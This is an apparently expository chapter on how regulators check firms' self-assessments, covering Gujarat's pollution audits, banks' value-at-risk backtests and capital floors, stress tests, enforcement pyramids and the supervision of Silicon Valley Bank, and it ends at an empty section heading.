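Some regulators leave audits to private firms because they have too few inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an approved private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in a two-year experiment, published in 2013. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system, in which the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

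Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by poor equipment or careless work. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

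Because the researchers changed several things at once, they could not say how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central fund. An auditor whom the plant cannot replace has less reason to please it, but repeated measurements might have made auditors more honest even if the plants had kept paying them. A regulator that copied only the central fund might therefore see a smaller improvement. Gujarat's audits had also been very poor, so the same changes would probably achieve less where auditors already had reputations to protect.

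In a related experiment published in 2018, the same four researchers studied ordinary inspections at 960 plants in Gujarat. They roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, but average pollution hardly fell. The regulator was already using its own judgement to visit the most extreme polluters, and the extra visits mostly found violations too small for it to punish severely. In Gujarat, making audits more honest seems to have achieved more than adding inspections.

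A second engineer can check a reading of a chimney's emissions by measuring them again. A regulator would find it harder to catch a lenient system auditor, because there is no true value against which to check an opinion that a firm has a strong safety culture. The regulator could send a second team to audit a sample of the same firms and compare the findings. It could also arrange for a firm to hide a known weakness in its records, such as a hazard report that nobody had followed up, and see whether the auditor reported it.

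## Checking the risk estimates a firm makes itself

A numerical forecast is easier to check than an opinion about safety culture, because an auditor can compare it with what later happened. Banks' forecasts of their trading losses are among the easiest to check, since there is a new result to compare them with every trading day.

Since the late 1990s these forecasts have also helped to set banks' capital requirements, the minimum amounts of shareholders' money or similar funding that banks must have to absorb losses. Banks generally prefer to operate with less capital, so basing the requirement on a bank's own forecast gives the bank a reason to make that forecast low.

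### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that countries write into their own rules. In April 1993 it proposed a single method for calculating how much capital banks needed to cover losses from changes in market prices. Large banks objected that their own models were far more accurate and that running two systems would waste money. According to the Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995), the banks also complained that the standard method gave them too little incentive to improve their risk management, because it did not recognise the best techniques.

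In 1994 the Committee asked 15 banks to estimate the risk of the same portfolio of about 350 positions. Their answers differed widely. Some banks had misunderstood what was in the portfolio, and some used cruder methods for options than others. After allowing for this, the Committee found that slightly over half of the answers were reasonably close together. It decided to accept banks' models but to prescribe some of their settings.

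The models estimate value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1% for a 99% model. The rules adopted in January 1996 required banks to calculate it daily over a ten-day period, using at least a year of market data. As the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out, a bank needed capital equal to the previous day's value at risk or three times the average of the last 60 business days, whichever was higher. Banks could convert a one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten. A bank with an average one-day value at risk of $10 million would therefore need about

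$10 million × 3.16 × 3 = $95 million.

Many banks thought the multiplier of three was far too high. Most of the critics who commented on the American version suggested a minimum of one, according to the summary in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996). The Basel Committee kept the multiplier at three because markets can change abruptly, extreme price movements are more common than many models assume, and no model adequately captures exceptional events.

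Supervisors also had to approve each model, and the conditions for approval were meant to build skill inside the bank. The bank had to have a risk control unit independent of its traders, use the model in its daily risk management, and involve senior managers. The OCC (1996) told American national banks to review their models independently at least once a year. Outside reviewers were to concentrate on whether the bank's own validation process was adequate, so their review was largely a system audit. The United States went further than the Basel standard by requiring banks with significant trading to build a model instead of letting them choose the standard method.

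### Working through the backtest

Supervisors use a backtest to check how accurate a model's forecasts are. The bank compares each day's value at risk with that day's trading result and counts an exception whenever it lost more than the model had forecast. Every quarter, it adds up the exceptions over the last 250 trading days. A correct 99% model should produce an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions over that period.

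The actual number varies by luck. If losses exceed the forecast on a share *p* of days, and each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

*P*(*k*) = [250! / (*k*! × (250 − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.01, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to about 89%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time. If the true exception rate is twice the stated rate, *p* = 0.02 and the chances are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, so the model has four or fewer exceptions about 44% of the time.

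The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting* (1996) divides the results into three zones, with a higher multiplier for more exceptions.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for a model with twice the exception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40, 3.50, 3.65, 3.75, 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
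| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Moving the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other. If supervisors failed models at seven exceptions instead of five, they would fail only 1.4% of correct models but pass 76% of models with twice the exception rate. The Committee therefore created a yellow zone, in which the supervisor normally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound.

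The bank has to explain its exceptions, the days when its losses exceeded its risk estimate. An overseas office may have reported its positions wrongly, or, in one of the Basel Committee's examples, the computer may be "dividing by 250 when it should be dividing by 225". The bank may also have been unlucky. A supervisor learns more about the risk function from these explanations than from the number of exceptions, especially if the bank had already found the fault itself.

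A longer record would also help supervisors detect inaccurate models. A model with twice the stated exception rate would stay in the green zone in each of three separate years only about 8% of the time. But a correct model would leave the green zone at least once in ten years about 68% of the time, so supervisors still need to listen to firms' explanations.

The higher multiplier is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose trading results follow the normal distribution. A model with a 2% exception rate then reports a value at risk about 12% too low. Averaged over all possible backtest results, its multiplier is 3.32, while a correct model's is 3.05. Measured against the true value at risk, the bank's average capital requirement is

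0.883 × 3.32 = 2.93

with the flawed model and 3.05 with the correct one. The bank needs about 4% less capital even if its supervisor imposes every penalty. With a 5% exception rate it needs about 9% less, because the multiplier stops rising at four. These figures ignore the extra scrutiny and the risk of losing approval, which are probably what a bank fears more.

Supervisors do impose the penalty on large banks. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports one case, from a volatile period when several American banks had exceptions. The current Basel standard keeps the three zones and adds a stronger sanction, which requires a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year to go back to the standard method.

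### Disasters that have not happened yet

A 99% value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses are on the remaining 1% of days. Suppose two banks each report a value at risk of $10 million. The first loses $11 million on its worst days, while the second has sold insurance against a market crash and would lose $1 billion in a crash. Their backtests would look the same in most years.

If a crash happens once in 5,000 trading days on average, or about every 20 years, the chance that one falls within a 250-day backtest is

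1 − (4,999/5,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

A supervisor would need about 60 years of results to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such crash. The crash would add a single exception to the count, so the bank could lose $1 billion and remain in the green zone. The Basel Committee said that supervisors should worry more about very large exceptions, but the multiplier depends on how many exceptions there are.

The OCC even allowed American banks to exclude exceptions caused by major political events, natural disasters or sudden abnormal changes in interest rates or exchange rates. That is fair if the aim is to avoid punishing banks for bad luck, but it discards the days most useful for judging how a bank would cope with a disaster.

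Results from the financial crisis show that a clean record gives little assurance that a risk model is sound. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected exceptions at some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. A correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged 0.09, which suggests that their models were, if anything, too cautious. From 2007 to 2009 they averaged 1.52. Over the whole period from 2002 to 2013 the average was 0.54, close to what a correct model would produce, even though the models had failed during the crisis.

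Estimates are harder to check for risks without daily results. A developer of a new technology might forecast a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe. The probability of ten years without one is about 99% if the forecast is right and about 90% if the true annual chance is 1%, so ten quiet years would do little to show which is correct.

### Evidence that banks shade their estimates

Begley and colleagues found a pattern in banks' exceptions that ordinary modelling mistakes don't easily explain, although such mistakes could explain the surge during the crisis. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average. Weak banks may well take more risk, but a correct model would raise its forecast to match, so they would still have an exception on only one day in a hundred.

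Banks that are short of capital benefit more from a low risk forecast, because raising money from shareholders is especially expensive for them. Any penalty for forecasting too low comes later, when the bank may have recovered. At banks with less equity, reported value at risk also responded less to recent market volatility, so these banks may have been choosing more lenient assumptions.

Some banks might simply have had poor models and lost capital in the same crisis that exposed those models. Begley and colleagues addressed this possibility by comparing banks just above and just below the line between green and yellow. The fifth exception raises the multiplier by 0.40, but the sixth adds only 0.10, so a bank already in yellow has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This comparison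 assumes that the two groups had equally good models, which may not be quite true because a fifth exception is itself some evidence of a worse model. But a difference in model quality is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

Risk estimates for loans are harder to check than those for trading. From 2007 the Basel II rules let banks use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default within a year. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers, each with a 0.38% chance of default, the median in the German study described below. The bank should expect about four defaults a year. If it reduced its estimates by a quarter, it would predict about three, and a supervisor could not tell from one year's defaults which estimate was right.

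Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to compare different banks' risk estimates for the same company. Supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years one bank's estimate could affect its capital requirement while another bank's did not. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the requirement, which reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

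Behn and colleagues also calculated that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates. This figure is less useful for judging the banks' honesty because it is a rough calculation for a period that included a severe downturn, and some of the gap may come from defaults the banks didn't expect. Comparing estimates for the same company in the same year removes most of that problem.

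The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans covered by approved models, although they reported those loans as safer. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues took this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk and priced it. A supervisor could use the same check, and ask a bank to explain why it charges a borrower it calls safe the rate it would charge a risky one.

Banks underestimated risk more on loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered the numbers on old loans. An auditor who searched for altered records would probably have found nothing. The bias was also greater where banks had more to gain, including at banks with less capital.

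In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* by Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. The study covered 15 very large banks, some of them foreign, from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loans, while another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default, and the link was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

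Plosser and Santos found that when a bank had less capital, it estimated risk less pessimistically. They compared each bank with itself over time, so the link is unlikely to arise only because cautious banks both hold more capital and estimate risk more pessimistically. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, so these banks seem to have priced loans using information that they left out of their estimates. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos 2018), reached the same conclusions.

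Banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks often estimated the risk of the same loans differently, but that only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link some of the disagreement to differences between credit models and to private information. Supervisors should therefore look for a bank whose estimates are consistently low, particularly when its capital is also low. Plosser and Santos warn that if supervisors compare banks openly, each bank may start to report what it expects the others to report.

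JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how hard it can be to tell deliberate understatement of risk from error. The bank's investment office was exceeding its value-at-risk limit in January when the bank approved a new model that roughly halved the reported figure. JPMorgan later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* describes how the bank went back to the 2011 method in May and restated its figures. The office's trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The spreadsheet error may have been innocent, but people under pressure to lower the reported risk had little reason to question a model that did so.

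### Floors under the models

Regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's model can reduce its capital requirement. The Basel Committee had introduced a similar limit in 1996, when it set a floor on one part of the trading requirement at 50% of the standard method's figure, but it removed the floor the following year.

In December 2017 it agreed a much broader one. Banks calculate capital requirements from risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Under the new floor, a bank must use

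the higher of its own total and 72.5% of the standard method's total.

If the standard method produces €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The same package set minimum values for some estimates and stopped banks from using the most flexible models for loans to large companies.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain by shading its estimates, but it still leaves plenty of room to shade them. A bank whose honest estimate is 90% of the standard figure could shade it by 15%, about the amount Behn and colleagues found, and still be above the floor at 76.5%. Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing from lowering its estimates further or from making its model more accurate. Regulators originally accepted banks' models to reward better risk measurement, and the floor removes part of that reward.

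The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025 and is due to raise it to 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027. The United States has had a stricter version since the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which stops large banks from using their own models to reduce their capital requirements below the standard ones. In 2023, American regulators proposed ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk. Banks campaigned against the wider package, and the regulators did not adopt the proposal.

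The newer Basel standard still lets banks use their own models for trading risk, but it replaces value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. This measure at least takes account of how large the extreme losses are. In October 2025 the EU published rules for judging when a bank has materially changed such a model, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on RTS for materiality assessment for alternative internal model changes* (2025). JPMorgan's experience suggests that a model change is a good time for regulators to look closely, especially if the new model produces a lower risk estimate.

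Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without weighting them for risk. A bank can't reduce the capital it must hold under this ratio by calling its loans safe. But the ratio treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, so a bank limited only by it has a reason to choose the riskier asset. The leverage ratio therefore works better as an addition to risk-weighted capital requirements than as a replacement for them.

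### When the supervisor runs its own model

American stress tests reduce the supervisor's dependence on banks' own estimates. Each year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 33%. Banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. A bank can't adjust these models in its favour, though it can still misreport its data.

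In Europe's stress tests, banks project their losses under a common scenario using their own models, and supervisors then challenge the results. Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. The banks whose projected losses rose most because of the new scenario also had the largest reductions in projected losses from changes to their models. This is what one would expect if banks adjusted their models to get an acceptable result, and it is a reason for supervisors to run a model as well.

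The Federal Reserve first used the method in 2009, when it tested 19 large banks during the financial crisis. From 2011 it combined annual tests with a review of how each bank planned its capital. It could reject a bank's plan, and so restrict dividends and share buybacks, if the projected capital was too low, or if the process behind the projections was weak even though the projected capital was adequate.

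In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan because it found that the bank could not adequately estimate revenue and losses for important parts of its global business. Citigroup's projections showed enough capital, but it still had to drop a planned dividend increase. According to press reports, the bank spent about $180 million on improving its capital planning process in the second half of that year. Its plan passed in 2015.

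Few regulators have had such a direct way to penalise a poor risk function before it caused a loss. The rejection was public and affected shareholders immediately, and the chief executive could not treat it as a technical matter for the risk department. The bank also had a reason to do its own modelling well, even though the Federal Reserve had a model, because it had to defend both its projections and how it produced them.

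Large banks brought their risk and finance departments together to produce projections, collected better data, and expanded the teams that check models. Boards spent more time challenging the assumptions. In a 2019 review, the former Federal Reserve officials Donald Kohn and Nellie Liang concluded that the tests had improved capital planning and risk management. Much of the evidence for this comes from supervisors, who were in effect judging their own programme, and some of the new work was probably documentation for examiners. But the Citigroup case makes it hard to believe that banks changed only their documentation.

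The Federal Reserve stopped rejecting most banks' capital plans over weak processes in 2019 and phased out the power for the rest soon afterwards. It last rejected a plan on these grounds in 2018, when it failed Deutsche Bank's American business. Examiners still assess capital planning, but a bank with a poor process no longer risks failing publicly each year. Since 2020 the stress test has instead helped set an extra capital requirement. If a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets in the projection, it needs a buffer of three percentage points plus a year of planned dividends. The buffer is never less than 2.5 points.

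This change made the Federal Reserve's estimate more important and the bank's own projection less so. A bank now has more reason to predict the results of the Federal Reserve's model than to improve its own. That would be a form of crowding out, although I know of no study that measures it.

The Federal Reserve long kept many details of its models secret, partly because it feared that banks would copy them and all miss the same risks. Banks complained that they could not challenge a secret calculation that set their capital requirements. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and to take comments on both the models and the scenarios. Outsiders may well find mistakes, but a bank that knows the formula can also buy assets whose risk the model understates, which would bring back much of the problem that the supervisor's own model was meant to avoid.

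Unlike backtests, stress tests can include events that have not happened, but only if someone thinks of them. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed falling interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the tests, failed in 2023 after rates had risen sharply.

### Closer supervision and bank risk

Supervision involves more than backtests and stress tests. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser examined supervisors' work as a whole in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, simply comparing banks that get more attention with those that get less could make supervision look harmful.

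Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used the fact that the Federal Reserve divides its supervision among 12 regional districts. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each district, even after allowing for the banks' size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank may be among the largest in one district, while a similar bank in another district ranks below much larger ones. They matched such banks and compared them.

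The banks that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits, so supervisors don't seem to have reduced risk just by stopping them from lending.

Managers of a region's most prominent bank might be more careful because of its prominence, and matching can't completely rule this out. The study also measures supervision in general, so it can't show whether the benefit came from checking models, questioning managers or something else. Still, it is better evidence than a comparison of troubled banks with healthy ones, and it suggests that examiners' time is worth paying for.

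In their 2025 review, Behn and colleagues conclude that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits banks' discretion over the risk they report. A regulator could try to preserve that distance while giving examiners plenty of time at each bank by having a separate team, with no continuing relationship with the bank, decide whether to approve its model.

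## Choosing penalties and rewards

An examiner who finds that a bank's risk model is too lenient must then decide how severely to respond. A harsh response may make a cooperative firm hostile, while a mild one may lead it to ignore examiners. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed starting mildly and basing the next step on how the firm behaves.

### The two pyramids

Parker draws their enforcement pyramid with six rungs. The table applies them to a dairy that has stopped checking the temperature of its pasteuriser.

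| Rung, from the base up | What the regulator might do |
|---|---|
| Advice, persuasion and education | Explain why the checks matter and show staff how to do them |
| Negotiation and settlement | Agree a date by which the dairy will restart the checks |
| Notices, warning letters and administrative penalties | Order the checks in writing and impose a small fine |
| Civil penalties | Ask a court for a much larger fine |
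| Criminal penalties | Prosecute the company, or a manager who faked the records |
| Loss of licence | Close the dairy |

The regulator moves up a level only when the milder response has failed, and moves back down when the firm starts to cooperate, even if the firm has a bad history. The base is wide because most cases should end there. Starting at the base is a default, and would make little sense if the dairy's milk were already making people ill.

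Parker gives two reasons why Ayres and Braithwaite expected the enforcement pyramid to work. A manager who thinks only about money will find it cheaper to comply at the base than to resist as the penalties escalate. A manager who cares about doing right is less likely to resent a fine if the regulator tried persuasion first. The same firm often has both motives, and a regulator who begins with threats may lose the firm's willingness to do right.

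The other pyramid ranks types of regulation, and the state applies it to a whole industry. At the base, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the state moves to enforced self-regulation. The next level is command regulation, in which the state writes the rules. Inspectors can at first choose whether to punish a breach, but at the level above they must punish it. Each step up costs both sides more and leaves firms less freedom, so firms that value writing their own rules have a reason not to abuse the privilege.

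That reason is weaker than it looks, because the whole industry shares the punishment. A careful firm could lose its freedom because a competitor was careless, and a careless firm might escape punishment because its competitors behaved well. The enforcement pyramid avoids this problem because the regulator responds to each firm separately. A regulator could reduce the problem by moving individual firms between types of regulation.

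### The game behind the pyramid

The political scientist John Scholz developed much of the theory in 1984, when he modeled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
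|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 3, regulator 3 | Firm 0, regulator 4 |
| Firm evades | Firm 4, regulator 0 | Firm 1, regulator 1 |

A firm that complies with the rules can meet their purpose cheaply if the regulator is flexible, but must also satisfy every technicality if the regulator is strict. A firm that evades the rules saves money if the regulator is flexible, but spends it on lawyers if the regulator is strict. If the two sides meet only once, the firm evades and the regulator is strict, so each gets a payoff of 1. Each would have got 3 if the firm had complied and the regulator had been flexible.

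They can do better if they expect to meet again. Scholz suggested that the regulator play tit-for-tat, which means being flexible at first and then copying whatever the firm did in the previous round. A firm that evades once now gains 1, because it gets 4 and not 3. In the next round it faces a strict regulator, and if it complies to win back the regulator's trust it gets 0 and not 3. Let *w* be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one, and *d* the chance that the regulator notices the evasion. Evading is worth it only if

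1 > 3 × *w* × *d*.

If the regulator detects every violation, a firm will comply as long as the next round matters at least a third as much as this one (*w* ≥ 1/3). A bank that expects to see its examiners every year easily meets this condition. A contractor who will leave the state when the job ends has a *w* close to zero, so tit-for-tat gives it no reason to comply.

If the regulator notices only a quarter of evasions, the expected loss is at most 0.75, and the firm evades however patient it is. This is a serious problem for regulating internal risk functions, because it is harder for an inspector to notice that a compliance director has stopped asking awkward questions than to see smoke. A regulator that only reads documents will notice few evasions (a low *d*), so it will often be flexible with firms that don't deserve it.

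A regulator can also mistake an honest accident for evasion and become strict. The firm may then stop volunteering information, and the regulator will see good reason to stay strict. Two players who both follow tit-for-tat can keep punishing each other for a long time after one error. Regulators can make this less likely by asking the firm to explain a failure before responding, as bank supervisors do with backtest exceptions.

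The 3 in the formula is the firm's loss from strict treatment. If the loss from the regulator's harshest response were only 0.5, the firm would always gain by evading. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have very severe penalties in reserve, though they expected regulators to use them rarely. But a severe penalty deters a firm only if the firm believes the regulator would impose it. Suppose a violation earns a company $10 million and inspectors catch one in four. A fine of just over $40 million would deter the company if every violation caught were certain to be fined. If the company thinks the regulator has only a one-in-ten chance of daring to impose the fine, it would have to exceed $400 million.

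A regulator whose only strong power is to close the firm is in a weak position, because no government wants to close a city's only water company over a missing risk assessment. Intermediate penalties, such as the block on Citigroup's dividend increase, let the regulator punish a firm without harming the public it is trying to protect.

### Rewarding firms that report themselves

The game does little to help a regulator learn about violations it would not have found itself. Regulators usually address this by offering lower penalties to firms that confess. Since 1995 the EPA has waived the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

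The discount is so generous because a company that keeps quiet may never be caught. Suppose the normal fine is $1 million and inspectors would find the violation one time in ten. Keeping quiet costs the company $100,000 on average, so halving the fine would not persuade it to confess. The reduced fine would have to be below $100,000, and lower still if confessing means paying for repairs that the company could otherwise put off. If inspectors would find the violation six times in ten, halving the fine would be enough, so more effective inspection lets the regulator offer a smaller discount.

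A company that confesses also promises to police itself, but it may not keep the promise. In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined this at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had poor compliance records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

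The results for surveillance and threats differ, even though a plant under heavy inspection presumably knows what inspectors can do to it. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a threat attached to the promise weakens managers' sense that they chose to make it, much as Frey's theory would predict. General surveillance reminds managers that the law matters without weakening that sense.

Selection could produce the same pattern. A plant that comes forward unthreatened probably has managers who already want to improve, while a threat also brings in plants whose managers only want the threat to go away. This second group would keep fewer promises even if the threat had no effect on anyone's motives. Promises made under threat are less reliable under either explanation, so the difference hardly matters to a regulator choosing whom to trust. It does matter to a regulator deciding whether to make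 threats, because if selection is the whole explanation, a threat still gains some extra promises, and a few of those plants may keep them.

In a second study, published in 2011, Toffel and Short tested whether plants that reported their own violations became cleaner. They compared these plants, before and after reporting, with similar plants that had not reported. The self-reporting plants improved their compliance and environmental performance, and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example. Regulators also inspected them less often afterwards, which Toffel and Short thought was justified.

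Fewer inspections give inspectors fewer chances to find violations, so the result for accidental releases is a useful separate check. The main problem with both measures is that a plant may report itself because a new manager is cleaning up, which matching on size, industry and past record can't detect. The self-report would then be a sign of improvement rather than its cause, though it would still help a regulator decide where to send inspectors next.

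Companies may also report mainly minor violations. In a 2004 study of the EPA's policy, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned record-keeping. A plant could receive fewer visits because it reported a late form, without disclosing its serious problems.

The first of Short and Toffel's two studies suggests that plants keep their promises because inspectors keep coming, but the second found that inspectors came less often once a plant had promised. The plants in the second study improved anyway, so a modest reduction in inspections seems safe. Ending visits to self-reporting plants altogether would go well beyond this evidence. Regulators should also withhold the reward of fewer inspections from firms with poor records until they have improved, since their promises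 were the least reliable.

### When firms reject the law

Few researchers have tested responsive regulation directly. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker did so in 2009, using a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces the laws against price-fixing and misleading consumers. The commission had investigated only some of the 999 respondents.

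Nielsen and Parker separated two ideas that the pyramid combines. One is tit-for-tat, in which the regulator becomes harsher or milder as the firm's conduct changes. The other, drawn from restorative justice, is that the regulator should treat the firm respectfully and get it to accept responsibility and repair the harm. Their results only partly supported the theory.

A survey of this kind would be unlikely to produce a clear answer even if the theory were right. The same manager described how the commission had behaved and how well the firm complied, and a manager with a grievance might describe both too negatively. Under the theory, regulators should also be harsher to firms that behave badly, so a simple comparison will make harshness look harmful, as with bank supervision. A better test would randomly assign some firms to a regulator that escalates on a fixed schedule, but few agencies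 would be willing to try this.

Parker had described a deeper problem in a 2006 article on the commission's campaign against cartels. She began with what the lawyer John Coffee called the deterrence trap, in which the chance of detection is so low that a fine large enough to deter would be more than many companies could pay. Responsive regulators try to escape this trap by adding a moral message, so that managers obey because they come to see price-fixing as wrong and not only because they fear the fine.

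Many Australian business people thought the commission was treating ordinary commercial conduct as if it were theft, and they resented the publicity it sought for its cases. Parker called the commission's dilemma the compliance trap. A regulator that presses its moral message on people who reject it provokes resentment and political complaints, but without that message it has only fines that are too small to deter. Businesses did complain, and a government review in 2003 recommended a code of conduct for the commission's dealings with the media.

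The trap limits another of Parker's recommendations. When a regulator can't fine a large company heavily enough, she says, it can publicise the offence and rely on customers, investors and the company's peers to add penalties of their own. This works only if those people disapprove of the offence. In Parker's view, a regulator can't create that disapproval alone and needs politicians to treat the offence as serious. Australia made cartel conduct a crime in 2009, which at least made it clear that the law treats it as serious.

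Penalties for neglecting a risk system are especially likely to cause this kind of resentment, because the offence can look like missing paperwork. Inspectors can reduce the resentment by tying each penalty to a hazard that the neglect left in place. In California, injuries fell after citations for specific failures but not after citations for a missing document.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners have more enforcement measures available than most regulators. They can escalate from an informal remark to a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct, then to a negotiated agreement, and then to a public order or a fine. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 while its examiners were still using the milder measures.

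The bank's assets had roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, examiners issued six findings about the bank's management of cash and funding in November 2021, but still rated it satisfactory in that area. In May 2022 they criticised its board, its risk management and its internal audit. That August they lowered its management rating and began drafting an informal agreement, which they had not finished when the bank failed seven months later.

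Silicon Valley Bank's internal risk function was weak throughout. The bank had no permanent head of risk for most of 2022. When its own model showed that rising rates would hurt it more than its limits allowed, it removed the breach by changing the model's assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there. JPMorgan had similarly adopted a more convenient model ten years earlier. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of bonds, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion.

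Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision at the time, concluded that supervision had not worked with "sufficient force and urgency". He also blamed the bank's managers and weakened regulations in his review, according to Fortune (2023).

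In Barr's view, the examiners identified the bank's weaknesses but failed to move up the pyramid to stronger responses. In terms of the game, the regulator stayed flexible round after round while the bank did not fix its problems. A 31st finding at the same level of the pyramid as the first 30 gives managers little reason to expect a different response next time.

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr in 2025, instead thinks examiners spread their attention over policies, procedures and documents when they should have concentrated on the risks that could destroy the bank. The timing of the findings gives her view some support. Interest-rate risk mattered most, but examiners did not tell the bank to expect a formal finding about its interest-rate model until November 2022, after rates had been rising for eight months.

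But several of the findings about process were correct and important. A bank with a functioning board and a head of risk would have been less likely to adjust its model to remove an unwelcome result. Examiners would have had less warning if they had ignored governance. The funding findings of 2021 also concerned a clearly material risk, and nobody escalated them quickly. Slow escalation therefore explains more of the failure than misplaced attention does, though having 31 findings with no clear order of importance probably made delay easier.

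The Federal Reserve has since hired an outside firm, Starling, to review Silicon Valley Bank's failure again. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bowman objecting that several government reviews had already blamed deregulation she had voted for, and that the new review might be meant to shift the blame. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* summarises the first findings, released in September 2026, as blaming a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff, not deregulation. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), the review found that staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main vulnerabilities.

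These findings fit Barr's account of slow escalation better than the idea that examiners were looking in the wrong place. However, they do not independently confirm it, because the preliminary report mainly assesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*).

### New limits on what examiners may cite

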